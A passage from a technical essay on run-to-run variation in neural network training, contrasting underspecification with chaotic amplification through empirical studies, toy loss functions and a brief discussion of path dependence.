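| Predicting acute kidney injury | 15 | similar scores | reliance on hospital routine, as opposed to the patient's condition, varied |

In the image experiment, the stress tests used ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with added defects such as pixelation, motion blur or altered contrast. How well a network handled one defect was a poor predictor of how well it handled another. The runs therefore differed in their particular strengths, not just in overall quality, and the ordinary test did not measure these differences. Results on the defective images still varied between runs of the larger BiT networks, even though these networks had already learned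 from about 300 million images and the seed varied only in the last stage of training.

Practitioners pretrain BERT at length on general text, then briefly fine-tune it for a specific task. The researchers repeated the pretraining with five seeds and fine-tuned each resulting network with 20 seeds, so they could separate the effects of the two stages. Some of the stress tests measured whether a network relied on stereotypes, for instance by using the typical gender of an occupation to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The pretraining seed influenced these tendencies, which shows that the effects of an arbitrary choice can persist through later training on new data.

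The kidney example shows why a network may have several equally good clues. Hospital records contain physiological measurements and operational details, such as the time of day and which laboratory tests doctors ordered. They order certain tests when they are already worried about a patient. Both kinds of information help to predict kidney injury in the hospitals that supplied the data, but the networks differed in how much they used each, so their accuracy would differ at a hospital with other routines.

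The medical results are weaker evidence than the image results. With only ten runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. A subgroup is also smaller than the whole test set, so its score varies more by chance, as Jordan's formula for test-set variance implies. In the skin experiment, trained laypeople estimated each patient's skin type from photographs, which adds further error. Showing that the networks truly differ in quality on a stress test requires checking that the spread persists when the test set grows.

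### Six seeds in speech recognition

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) made that check in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. Using six seeds, they adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser built around a language model, to 460 hours of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. They tested the resulting models on more audiobook recordings and on Common Voice, a collection with a wider range of speakers and accents. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

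The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on the ordinary development set, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice. The seed with the best score on the audiobooks had the worst on Common Voice, so a team that chose its network by the audiobook score, as is usual, would have chosen the worst of the six for Common Voice speakers.

Those two ranges somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because harder recordings produce more errors and leave more room for variation. The researchers divided each standard deviation by the average error rate and got 1.1% on the easy audiobook set, 4.7% on a harder audiobook set and 18.6% on Common Voice, still about 17 times the figure for the easy set. Difficulty explains part of this rise, but the change of domain explains most of it.

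To find out whether a small test set was causing the variation across seeds, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. They measured the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's. The larger set reduced sampling uncertainty ninefold, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219, so the seeds had produced recognisers that treated accents differently.

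The differences also affected conclusions about fairness. On a second collection, Fair-Speech, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, spanned 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual confidence interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. To gauge the seed's effect, the researchers also varied how heavily the system compresses the audio before it reaches the language model. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. But compression mattered far more than the seed for the gaps by age and gender.

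All the runs started from the same weights, so the starting weights can't have caused the spread in results. The seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout. Turning dropout off in four of the runs left 78% of the spread on the main fairness measure and more than 90% on three others. The order of the data is therefore the most likely source, but the researchers didn't control GPU rounding, so they can't rule it out.

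Repeating the experiment with a larger version of the model, Granite-Speech-8B, gave a range of 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The smaller range doesn't show that larger models are more stable, because this repetition used only three seeds and a range tends to widen as runs are added. Training for three epochs instead of one increased the spread, while a larger and more varied set of recordings reduced but did not eliminate it. The study covers one family of models and one language.

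### What does the choosing

If the data leave several solutions open, some other part of the pipeline must determine which one a run reaches. Training systematically favours some solutions, although the outcome looks random in the experiments above because they varied the seed. Cortesi and colleagues measured one of these biases by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

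Their networks predicted the next-day volatility of American shares, or how much each share's price would fluctuate. The study trained four kinds of network with each of three optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD); Adam, which adapts the step for each weight separately; and the newer Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a whole. It trained each of the 12 combinations with 13 seeds and used a test set of 564,795 observations.

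Most of the combinations were about equally accurate. The researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the average errors in 59 of the 66 possible pairs. Since this doesn't show that the errors were equal, they also counted how many pairs were equivalent within a fixed margin. Errors were about 0.58 on their scale, and none of the pairs passed at a margin of 0.001, 31 passed at 0.005 and 45 at 0.010. How underspecified the pipeline looks depends on how small a difference in accuracy one cares about.

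The networks' predictions differed more than the sizes of their errors did. In the decisive comparisons, two optimisers started from the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order. In 11 of the 12, the resulting networks' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs of either optimiser alone. The exception was Adam against Muon in a transformer, where changing the optimiser made no more difference than repeating the run. Across the comparisons, predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Anyone trading on the forecasts would have noticed the difference, because two of the simplest networks gave nearly the same return for the risk taken, but one required about 55% more trading than the other.

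This result is hard to explain by amplification alone. Changing the optimiser alters the very first step, and a chaotic process would soon separate the two runs completely. But if both optimisers drew from the same distribution of solutions, their runs would end up no further apart than repeated runs with the same optimiser. They ended up further apart, so the two optimisers must tend towards different solutions. Cortesi and colleagues therefore describe the optimiser as an implicit prior, meaning an unstated preference among solutions.

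They also found that the loss alone may not determine where a run stops. When they continued training one of their SGD networks with a tenth of the learning rate, the largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling. The larger steps had kept the network where it was. In that case, the solution depended on the learning rate, which most practitioners adjust for speed or accuracy.

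The choice of optimiser does not explain all the variation, since runs with the same optimiser but different seeds still differed. For the simplest network trained with Adam, the average distance between two seeds was 0.040, compared with 0.054 from a network trained with Muon. Share prices are also an extreme case, because they are so noisy that a simple linear formula had a lower average error than any of the neural networks. The data therefore gave little basis for choosing between them. There is much less uncertainty about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog.

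### Where the data settle the answer

These cases support an argument about why runs agree on some inputs and not others. Runs can disagree on an input only if the predictors that the pipeline can return give different answers to it, and how often they disagree depends on how the pipeline distributes its runs among those predictors. The ordinary score stays steady across runs because the pipeline selects for it, but the pipeline doesn't select for the other properties in the same way, so they can vary.

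The argument fits Jordan's CIFAR-10 results, in which nearly all runs had the same true accuracy but made different mistakes. It is also another possible explanation for Summers and Dinneen's finding that varying the starting weights, data order or rounding produces the same amount of disagreement between runs. If each source of randomness spreads runs over the same set of predictors in the same proportions, two runs will disagree by the same amount on average, whichever source is varied. Jordan's regularised linear model is the limiting case, with one best solution and almost no variation between runs.

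This explanation can become circular. For the epidemic, the equations show in advance which quantity the data determine and which they leave open. Nobody has such equations for a large network, and researchers usually infer from differences between runs that the data left an answer open. Used this way, the explanation can't be proved wrong. Researchers can test it by predicting where runs will differ, or by changing what the data determine and checking whether the differences change too. The speech experiment comes close to such a test, because the team knew beforehand that audiobooks contain little evidence about many accents, and the runs diverged on accents.

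### Why would one bit be enough?

The main objection is that underspecification explains why several endpoints exist but not why changing one bit should send a run to a different one. D'Amour and colleagues note that small changes to a pipeline are often enough to change which predictor it returns. They use this sensitivity to detect underspecification, but that use doesn't explain why the sensitivity exists.

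In the epidemic model, the good fits form a smooth curve of pairs $(\beta, D)$, and gradient descent with small steps carries each starting guess to a nearby point on that curve. If the guess for $D$ changes by a billionth of a day, the fitted value and the forecast change by similarly small amounts. A problem can therefore have many solutions without being sensitive to tiny changes. If underspecification were the only cause of the differences between runs, we would expect almost no disagreement after a one-bit change, but Summers and Dinneen measured 10.6%.

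A defender can reply that ordinary seed variance does not depend on such tiny changes. A new seed redraws all the starting weights and reshuffles the data. Differences that large can lead to different solutions without any amplification, much as widely separated guesses do in the epidemic model. The one-bit result shows that training is also sensitive to far smaller differences, but that sensitivity may not be needed to explain why two seeds produce different networks.

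This reply works for runs with different seeds but not for same-seed reruns, which start with a difference in the last digits and can still end up as far apart as any other pair. To explain those reruns, defenders of underspecification have to accept that training enlarges small differences, though not necessarily exponentially. Those who favor chaos likewise have to accept that the data allow more than one solution, because amplification can't make two networks disagree about an answer shared by every solution that training can reach.

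## How each explanation can hold without the other

The epidemic model has many solutions but does not amplify small differences. A training problem can also have only one solution and still amplify small differences. Models with one or two weights can show both cases. They are far simpler than any useful network, but they follow the same update rule, and we can work out their behaviour exactly.

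### Many solutions and no amplification

Take a linear model that answers an input $(x_1, x_2)$ with $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, the slope is the same for both weights, and gradient descent changes both by the same amount:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \eta\,(w_1+w_2-2), \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \eta\,(w_1+w_2-2)$$

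The sum approaches 2, but the difference $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. A run that starts at $w_1 = a$ and $w_2 = b$ ends with the difference $a - b$, which is also the model's answer to the input (1, −1). Here are two runs at a learning rate of 0.25:

| Step | Run A: weights | Run A: answer to (1, 1) | Run A: answer to (1, −1) | Run B: weights | Run B: answer to (1, 1) | Run B: answer to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
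| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.25, 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.25, 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.375, 0.375 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.125, 1.125 | 1.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.4375, 0.4375 | 1.875 | 1 | 0.3125, 1.3125 | 1.625 | −1 |
| End | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 | −1 |

Both runs learn the training example and give opposite answers to the other input. If the starting weights are drawn independently with a standard deviation of 1, the answers to (1, −1) have a standard deviation of about 1.41 over many seeds. But adding $10^{-6}$ to one starting weight changes the trained network's answer to that input by exactly $10^{-6}$. The loss has no curvature along the line of solutions, so the multiplier $1-\eta\lambda$ is 1 in that direction, and a gap between two runs along the line keeps its size. Rounding errors can add up over the steps, but training does not amplify them.

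### Amplification with one solution

Now take a single weight $x$ between 0 and 4/3 and the loss $x^3/3 - x^2/2$, whose only lowest point in that interval is $x = 1$. To the left of 0 the function falls without end, so it would not serve as a real loss, but runs that start inside the interval stay there at the learning rates used here. At a learning rate of 3 the update is

$$x \leftarrow x - 3(x^2 - x) = x(4 - 3x)$$

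Writing $y = \tfrac34 x$ turns this into $y \leftarrow 4y(1-y)$, a case of the logistic map, which is a standard textbook example of chaos. Poulin and Touchette (2008), in *On a generalization of the logistic map*, explain why it is chaotic: if $y = \sin^2\varphi$, each step simply doubles the angle $\varphi$. An error in the angle therefore doubles too, and the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for almost every starting point. Two runs that start 0.001 apart separate within a few steps:

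| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 1.1200 | 1.1216 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.7168 | 0.7124 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 1.3258 | 1.3270 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.1173 | 0.0983 | 0.0190 |
| 6 | 0.4278 | 0.3640 | 0.0637 |
| 7 | 1.1621 | 1.0586 | 0.1035 |
| 8 | 0.5968 | 0.8725 | 0.2757 |

The doubling holds only on average. The gap shrinks at the third step, because both runs are then close to $x = 2/3$, where the multiplier $4 - 6x$ is zero. Over all eight steps the gap grows 276-fold, while steady doubling would make it grow 256-fold.

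Suppose the learning rate drops to 0.5 after step 8, as it might under a normal schedule. The update becomes $x(1.5 - 0.5x)$, which moves every point in the interval towards 1. Twenty more steps bring both runs to within about a millionth of 1, and would do the same for any other pair of runs. The large disagreement between the two runs at step 8 is therefore gone by the end of training.

The same thing can happen in logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier whose loss has a single minimum when no setting of the weights separates the two classes perfectly. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) reports that gradient descent finds this minimum when the steps are small. As the steps grow, the weights first alternate between two values, then cycle through longer and longer sequences, and finally move chaotically. A single minimum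 therefore doesn't prevent amplification unless the steps are also small.

### Both at once

The single-weight loss from the discussion of chaos, with its lowest points at −1 and 1, has both properties. Up to a constant it equals $(x^2-1)^2/4$, and its shape is called a double well. At a learning rate of 2 the update is

$$x \leftarrow x - 2(x^3 - x) = 3x - 2x^3$$

If $x = \sqrt2\sin\varphi$, each step triples $\varphi$. The quantity $x^2/2$ then follows one of the maps that Poulin and Touchette analyse, and its Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. A difference of $10^{-10}$ grows to order one after about $\ln(10^{10})/\ln 3 \approx 21$ steps.

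| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.251 | 0.001 |
| 2 | −0.156 | −0.166 | 0.010 |
| 3 | −0.461 | −0.488 | 0.027 |
| 4 | −1.187 | −1.232 | 0.045 |
| 5 | −0.215 | 0.044 | 0.259 |
| 6 | −0.624 | 0.133 | 0.757 |
| 7 | −1.386 | 0.394 | 1.780 |
| 8 | 1.169 | 1.059 | 0.110 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.5 changes the update to $1.5x - 0.5x^3$. In the range these runs cover, that update preserves the sign of $x$, so each run settles at 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of $x$ when the rate dropped. Both runs end at −1 if the rate drops after step 4, at opposite solutions if it drops after step 5, and at 1 if it drops after step 8.

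We can read this loss as a training set that determines $x^2$ and leaves the sign of $x$ open. The two finished models have different weights, but they make the same predictions wherever only $x^2$ matters and opposite predictions wherever the sign matters. A longer chaotic phase would make the outcome harder to predict, but it could not move two finished runs more than 2 apart.

Neither explanation applies when gradient descent minimizes a bowl-shaped loss such as $(x-1)^2/2$ with a small learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, each step halves the distance between $x$ and 1, so all runs converge to 1 and the gap between any two of them shrinks.

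| | One reachable solution | Several reachable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Small differences do not grow** | Bowl, rate 0.5: new seeds and nudges both leave the result unchanged | Two-weight model: new seeds change the answer a lot, and a nudge changes it by the nudge's own size |
| **Small differences grow exponentially** | Cubic loss, rate 3 and then 0.5: runs separate, then finish together | Double well, rate 2 and then 0.5: new seeds and tiny nudges can both reverse the result |

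Amplification affects which solution a run reaches and whether a rerun would reach the same one. The solution set limits how far apart the finished runs can be. In the two-weight model there is no such limit because the line of solutions is infinite, and the spread of the starting weights determines how far apart along it the runs finish.

### Changing the learning rate can change the cell

A loss function does not belong to one cell of the table permanently. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, studied gradient descent on several small problems, including two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. With suitable training data, the error in these problems follows one equation:

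$$z \leftarrow z\,\big[z^2 + (a-2)z + 1 - 2a\big]$$

The number $a$ plays the role of the learning rate. The double well obeys the same equation, with $z = \eta(x^2-1)$ and $a = \eta$, so their results apply to it directly. Farid computed what the weight does in the middle of the range. Together the two analyses give this sequence:

| Learning rate | Behaviour of the double well |
|---|---|
| up to 0.83 | the error shrinks at every step |
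| 0.83 to 1 | the error sometimes grows, but the run still settles |
| 1 to about 1.3 | the weight cycles through a fixed set of values |
| about 1.3 to 1.6 | mostly irregular motion on one side of zero |
| about 1.6 to 2 | mostly irregular motion that crosses between the sides |
| above 2 | the weight grows without limit |

At learning rates below 1, the double well has two solutions, and tiny differences between runs don't keep growing. Between about 1.3 and 1.6 the motion can be chaotic, but a run that starts near the solution at 1 stays positive and returns to that solution when the rate drops, so it can't reach the other one. Above 1.6, tiny differences can determine which solution a run reaches. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes a similar sequence for losses with many small dips. As the learning rate rises, the motion first becomes chaotic within one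 dip and then, at a slightly higher rate, extends to the others.

The table also shows that a rate of 2 is an extreme case for the double well, because training would fail at any higher rate. A rate of 3 is the same kind of limit for the cubic loss. These rates make the formulas exact, but they don't show how fast differences grow in a network tuned to train well.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) proves that the choice of solution can also become unpredictable in a problem with many weights. The basic problem is to find two lists of weights, $u$ and $v$, whose dot product $u\cdot v$ equals a target number $y$. Infinitely many pairs do so, and all of them minimize the loss. If each list contains a single weight, the two weights are equal, and $y = 1$, the gradient descent update is identical to the double well's.

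For almost every starting point, they derive a critical learning rate below which gradient descent converges and above which it does not. With a target of 1 and starting weights $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, their formula gives a critical rate of about 0.44. Well below the critical rate, the outcome is stable. At the critical rate, any neighbourhood of the starting point, however small, contains other starts that lead to solutions with arbitrarily large weights, and others that stall at a point that is not a solution. Knowing the starting weights more precisely therefore doesn't help predict where the run will end. All the solutions give the same product, though, so in this problem the sensitivity affects the weights but not the answer the model was trained to give.

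### Varying the size of the nudge

These models suggest an experiment to distinguish amplification from an open solution set in a real network. A researcher could train pairs of networks that differ only by a nudge, repeat this with nudges of many sizes, and plot the average final disagreement against nudge size.

While a gap is small, training multiplies it by some total factor, so the final difference is proportional to the nudge. It stops growing when it reaches the limit that the solution set imposes. For exponential growth at rate $\Lambda$ over $T$ steps, this gives roughly

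$$D(\varepsilon) \approx \min\big(D_{\max},\; C\,\varepsilon\, e^{\Lambda T}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the nudge, $D$ the final disagreement, $D_{\max}$ its limit and $C$ a constant. The curve therefore rises in proportion to the nudge and then flattens into a plateau, which begins at a nudge of about $e^{-\Lambda T}$. In the double well, we can calculate the share of nudged pairs that end at opposite solutions by counting how often the final sign changes as the starting point moves from −1 to 1:

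| Nudge | Two-weight model: change in the answer | Cubic loss: change after settling | Double well, 20 steps at rate 2: pairs that end apart | Double well, 40 steps at rate 2: pairs that end apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0 | about 50% | about 50% |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0 | about 50% | about 50% |
| $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 0 | 9% | about 50% |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0 | 0.09% | about 50% |

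If the disagreement between finished networks grows in proportion to the nudge, up to nudges as large as an ordinary change of seed, that points to many solutions without amplification. If the disagreement stays level down to the smallest possible nudge, that points to amplification together with several solutions. If neither nudges nor new seeds change the finished network, training can reach only one solution, and researchers would have to compare the runs partway through training to find out whether small differences had grown.

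A plateau, like the one-bit experiments, does not show how fast the differences grew. The smallest change to a 32-bit number near 1 is about $10^{-7}$, so a plateau that extends down to changes of that size shows only that training can enlarge a difference about ten million times. The double well does this in 15 steps, but a real run has tens of thousands of steps in which to do it.

If the average final distance between paired runs grows in proportion to the nudge, training does not amplify the nudge on average, but the solutions could still form either a continuous range or a few separate groups. For example, when the double well trains at a learning rate of 0.5 from the beginning, each run keeps the sign it started with. A nudge then matters only if it carries the starting point across zero, so the share of pairs that end apart is proportional to the nudge. Those pairs end 2 apart and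 the rest end together, so one has to look at individual pairs to see that the solutions form separate groups.

Two practical problems can distort the curve. If the hardware doesn't repeat its calculations exactly, rounding differences also nudge every run, and shrinking the deliberate nudge below their level will have no visible effect. With a test set of 10,000 images, the smallest measurable disagreement between labels is one image, so when the nudges are very small it is better to compare the numerical outputs that determine the labels.

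### What the curve looks like for real networks

Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes and Jordan's larger ones both produced networks that disagreed nearly as much as networks trained from different seeds, which suggested that disagreement plateaus as the change grows. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, measured disagreement across the whole range of change sizes. Their main example is a 12-layer image classifier trained on MNIST with half of the labels corrupted. During training, some units in its last hidden layer became inactive, and the starting weights affected which ones. On a grid of about 65,000 starting points, they counted 1,772 different sets of inactive units.

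They then trained pairs of networks from starting points a small distance apart and summarised the results by an exponent $\phi$:

$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}$$

Here $f$ is the share of pairs with different outcomes. If the exponent is 1, halving the nudge halves this share, while if it is 0, the share stays the same however small the nudge is. Over ten orders of magnitude, the measured exponent was 0.000, with an uncertainty of 0.002. Changing a weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent still left 47.7% of pairs with different sets of silent units. The result was the same on a CPU that repeated its calculations exactly, so uncontrolled rounding can't explain it.

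The networks' answers differed much less. Nudged pairs gave different answers on about 2.9% of inputs, again regardless of the size of the nudge. Training amplified even the smallest change enough to alter the internal structure of almost half the networks, but few of their answers changed. We would expect this if the training data determine most answers and leave a small share open.

When Ly and Gong lowered the learning rate enough, both the weights and the answers became reproducible, but the networks trained less well. They report similar results for other image classifiers and for a language model, with and without corrupted labels, in about 500,000 training runs.

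They go further than chaos and propose that the basins of different solutions are riddled, meaning that every starting point that leads to one solution has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. They establish the conditions for this in a network with four weights. The measured exponent there is 0.08, and a nudge to the starting point must become almost 10,000 times smaller to halve the share of runs that end in a different solution.

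The flat curve is weaker evidence of riddling in the larger networks, because the double well can produce one without riddled basins. After 20 steps at a rate of 2, the starting points that lead to 1 and to −1 alternate at intervals of about a billionth, and a much smaller nudge rarely changes the outcome. After 40 steps, the intervals are too narrow for a 64-bit number near 1 to resolve, so any nudge a computer can make falls on the flat part of the curve. Ly and Gong accordingly call their results for deep networks consistent with riddling and do not claim a proof.

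### Path dependence

AI safety researchers often discuss the same question as path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. They want to know whether what a check finds partway through training, such as the goals a system has acquired, would still be true of the finished system.

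They describe path dependence as high when early developments differ from run to run and persist, and as low when later training overwrites those developments and every run ends up much the same. They split the idea into eight properties, including variance across runs, sensitivity to small changes in the training setup, and whether outcomes form a continuous range or distinct clusters. They suspect that the eight properties tend to occur together, but say they have no proof.

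The small models show that at least some of these properties can occur without the others. The two-weight model varies a great deal across seeds but barely responds to small changes, and its outcomes form a continuous range. The double well at a rate of 2 also varies across seeds, but it responds to the smallest change, and its outcomes form two clusters.

Hebbar and Hubinger also reduce the idea to two simpler questions: how well the middle of a run predicts its end, and how well one run predicts another. Treating path dependence as a single scale assumes that when one answer is yes the other tends to be no. They leave open whether that is true, and in the four models every combination occurs:

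| Model | Do properties midway persist to the end? | Does one run predict another? |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl, small steps | yes | yes |
| Two-weight model | yes | no |
| Cubic loss, large steps and then small | no | yes |
| Double well, large steps and then small | no | no |

Only the two middle rows fit on a single scale from high to low path dependence. The models are too simple to show how common the other two combinations are among real networks, but they show that the mathematics doesn't require a single scale. One commenter on the post argued that path dependence probably differs between training processes, and that developers could treat it as a choice. The double well supports this, since changing only its learning rate moves it from one row to another.

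The reliability of a check also depends on its timing. While the double well trains at a rate of 2, the sign of its weight is almost useless for predicting the final sign more than a few steps ahead. Once the rate has dropped to 0.5, the sign never changes again, so a check then would be completely reliable.

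## Whether the divergence is chaotic in the strict sense

Comparisons of finished networks show that training enlarges tiny differences, but not whether the differences grow exponentially, as chaos requires, or more slowly. Researchers can learn more by measuring the difference between two runs throughout training, or by introducing a small difference at various times and seeing at which times it affects the final network.

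### Copying a network partway through training

Altintas and colleagues did both in 2025. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network for some number of steps.
2. Copy it and nudge the copy.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same data augmentation and repeatable GPU calculations.
4. Measure how far apart they finish.

Without a nudge the two networks finished identical, so the nudge must have caused any difference between them. Most tests used a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps (about 64 epochs), which reached about 89% accuracy. The nudge was either an extra gradient step on a random batch or random noise added to the weights. The researchers scaled it to a chosen fraction of the size of the starting weights.

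Their main measure was the loss barrier. They drew a straight line between the two finished sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, computed the training loss at 11 points along it, and recorded the largest rise above the level interpolated between the two ends:

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\alpha L(w)-(1-\alpha)L(w')\Big]$$

The double well $(x^2-1)^2/4$ has a loss of 0 at its solutions, −1 and 1, and a loss of 0.25 halfway between them, so the barrier is 0.25. If there is no barrier between two networks, researchers call them linearly connected and treat them as one group of solutions, which means that both runs started in the same basin.

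At the start of training, a nudge of 0.01% of the size of the weights was enough to produce a large barrier. Even a nudge to a single weight produced a barrier, although the change was well below the noise that ordinary hardware adds. The same nudges had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, after 125 steps (about a third of an epoch). Halfway through, only very large nudges, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

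A network nudged at the start goes through the same steps as one nudged at step 125, plus the first 125, so the extra divergence must come from those early steps. A falling learning rate can't explain the drop in sensitivity, because the learning rate rose until step 500. Altintas and colleagues attribute the early sensitivity mainly to the state of the network. This agrees with Herrmann and colleagues' finding that, in much smaller networks, the number of directions with negative curvature, along which gaps grow, fell during training.

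A barrier can also appear merely because two networks order their hidden units differently. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's answers unchanged, but averaging the swapped and unswapped weights produces a different network, which may work badly. Altintas and colleagues therefore looked for the reordering of one network's units that brought it closest to the other, measured the barrier again, and found that it had not shrunk. A better search might still find a reordering that removes the barrier. But earlier researchers had used the same method to lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, so reordered units are an unlikely explanation.

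### When a run commits to a basin

Earlier experiments had found a sensitive period at the beginning of training. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues and, separately, Fort and colleagues copied networks partway through training and gave the copies different batches and augmentation from then on. Altintas and colleagues recount that copies made near the start ended with barriers between them, but copies made after the first few epochs did not. A run seemed to settle into a basin within a few epochs, and later randomness only moved it among the solutions in that basin.

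The 2025 experiment also tests the effect of a nudge's size, since a single nudge can be much smaller or much larger than the ordinary noise of training. The nudge needed to create a barrier kept getting larger throughout the run, so commitment is gradual.

Commitment to a basin does not fix the weights, however. Altintas and colleagues also took a 50-layer ResNet that had finished training on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, nudging one copy at the first step. These are averages over two repetitions:

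| Size of the nudge, relative to the starting weights | Final distance between the weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

The largest nudge was a thousand times the smallest, but it left the two networks only about 2.5% further apart. If training had multiplied every nudge by the same factor, the final distances would also have differed a thousandfold. So fine-tuning enlarged even the smallest nudge almost to the limit, yet both networks stayed in one basin. A run can therefore be "stable", in the sense that no barrier separates the two networks, even when its final weights are very sensitive to small nudges.

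Longer pretraining usually made the image networks more stable in this sense, but it did not always do so for the language networks. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks, the network with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers on two of them.

### Why late noise still changes the accuracy

Summers and Dinneen's result seems to conflict with early commitment. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting a seed vary, and final accuracy still varied nearly as much as usual. Under early commitment, a run should have settled into its basin long before epoch 50.

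One difference between the experiments is that Altintas and colleagues nudged a network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end of training. We can see the effect in a simple model. Suppose each step multiplies the gap by $m$ and also adds a fresh random amount $\xi_t$ of typical size $s$:

$$\delta_{t+1}=m\,\delta_t+\xi_t$$

Continuing noise can separate two runs without any amplification. If $m=1$, a single nudge of size $s$ stays at size $s$. If random nudges of that size continue at every step, the gap follows a random walk and reaches about $s\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. With a batch size of 512, the remaining 450 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 44,000 steps, so the gap would grow to about $210\,s$. If training instead shrinks every gap by 1% per step, a single nudge soon vanishes, but continuing noise maintains a gap of about $7\,s$.

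Altintas and colleagues tested this difference by comparing a single nudge, scaled to match the noise of one training step, with noise that continued from the same moment. The single nudge never gave higher barriers than the continuing noise.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2020 experiments also used continuing noise and still found no barriers between copies made after the first few epochs. The choice of measure probably matters more. Summers and Dinneen measured the spread of accuracy, and networks in the same basin can make different mistakes. The two-weight model from the previous section is an extreme example. Every point on the line between its two finished runs fits the training example perfectly, so the barrier is zero, but the runs give opposite answers to the other input.

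The spread of accuracy on a finite test set is also weak evidence about whether runs end in different basins, because independent mistakes on individual images account for nearly all of the spread in Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs. Noise that only moves a run around within one basin could produce such a spread if it changed the answers to enough borderline images. Altintas and colleagues did find differences within a basin, where networks with no barrier between them still had measurably different internal activations.

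The two results are therefore compatible. After the first few epochs, noise rarely sends an image classifier to another basin, but it can still change which images the classifier gets wrong. The experiments used different networks and training lengths, so this explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could copy a network at many points in training and measure both the barrier and the disagreement for every pair.

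### The shape of the growth curve

Altintas and colleagues also recorded the distance between the weights and the height of the barrier during training. Neither grew exponentially. They conclude that the simple calculation of growth from curvature does not describe how these networks separate, and that researchers need to look for other mechanisms.

That is strong evidence against steady exponential growth over a whole run, but weaker evidence against a short exponential phase at the beginning. The distance curves for nudges of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable, which could not happen if training multiplied every gap by the same slowly growing factor. The small gaps must have caught up with the large ones early. Growing a thousandfold within the first 125 steps would take only 5.7% growth per step, a rate that the curvature calculation easily allows. Such a phase would take up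 only the first 0.5% of a 25,000-step plot. But small gaps would also catch up if training added a similar amount to every gap regardless of size, so the similarity of the curves does not show that the early growth was exponential.

In the small networks that Herrmann and colleagues studied, one of which had a single hidden layer of 20 units, the gap between runs grew exponentially at first and then more like a power of the number of steps. It kept growing even after the networks had reached their best performance, and the researchers could describe this late growth as the sum of a steady drift and a random walk. So most of the run was not chaotic, even though the early growth was clearly exponential.

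### Lyapunov exponents measured during training

The clearest exponential growth comes from the full-batch experiments on MNIST by Jiménez-González and colleagues, described earlier. Their network had 50,890 weights, and they calculated its finite-time exponent from the average distance $\bar d$ between the original and its nudged copies:

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{\bar d(\tau)}{\bar d(0)}$$

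Here $\tau$ is the number of steps before the distance stops growing. At a learning rate of 10, the average exponent is 0.68, so a gap of $10^{-8}$ would reach order one after $\ln(10^8)/0.68\approx 27$ steps, which is close to the 30 or so steps of growth.

The same transition from insensitive to sensitive training appeared in networks with 83 to 789,258 weights. The largest was a simple network trained on CIFAR-10 with a target accuracy of only 30%, so it was far from a practical image classifier.

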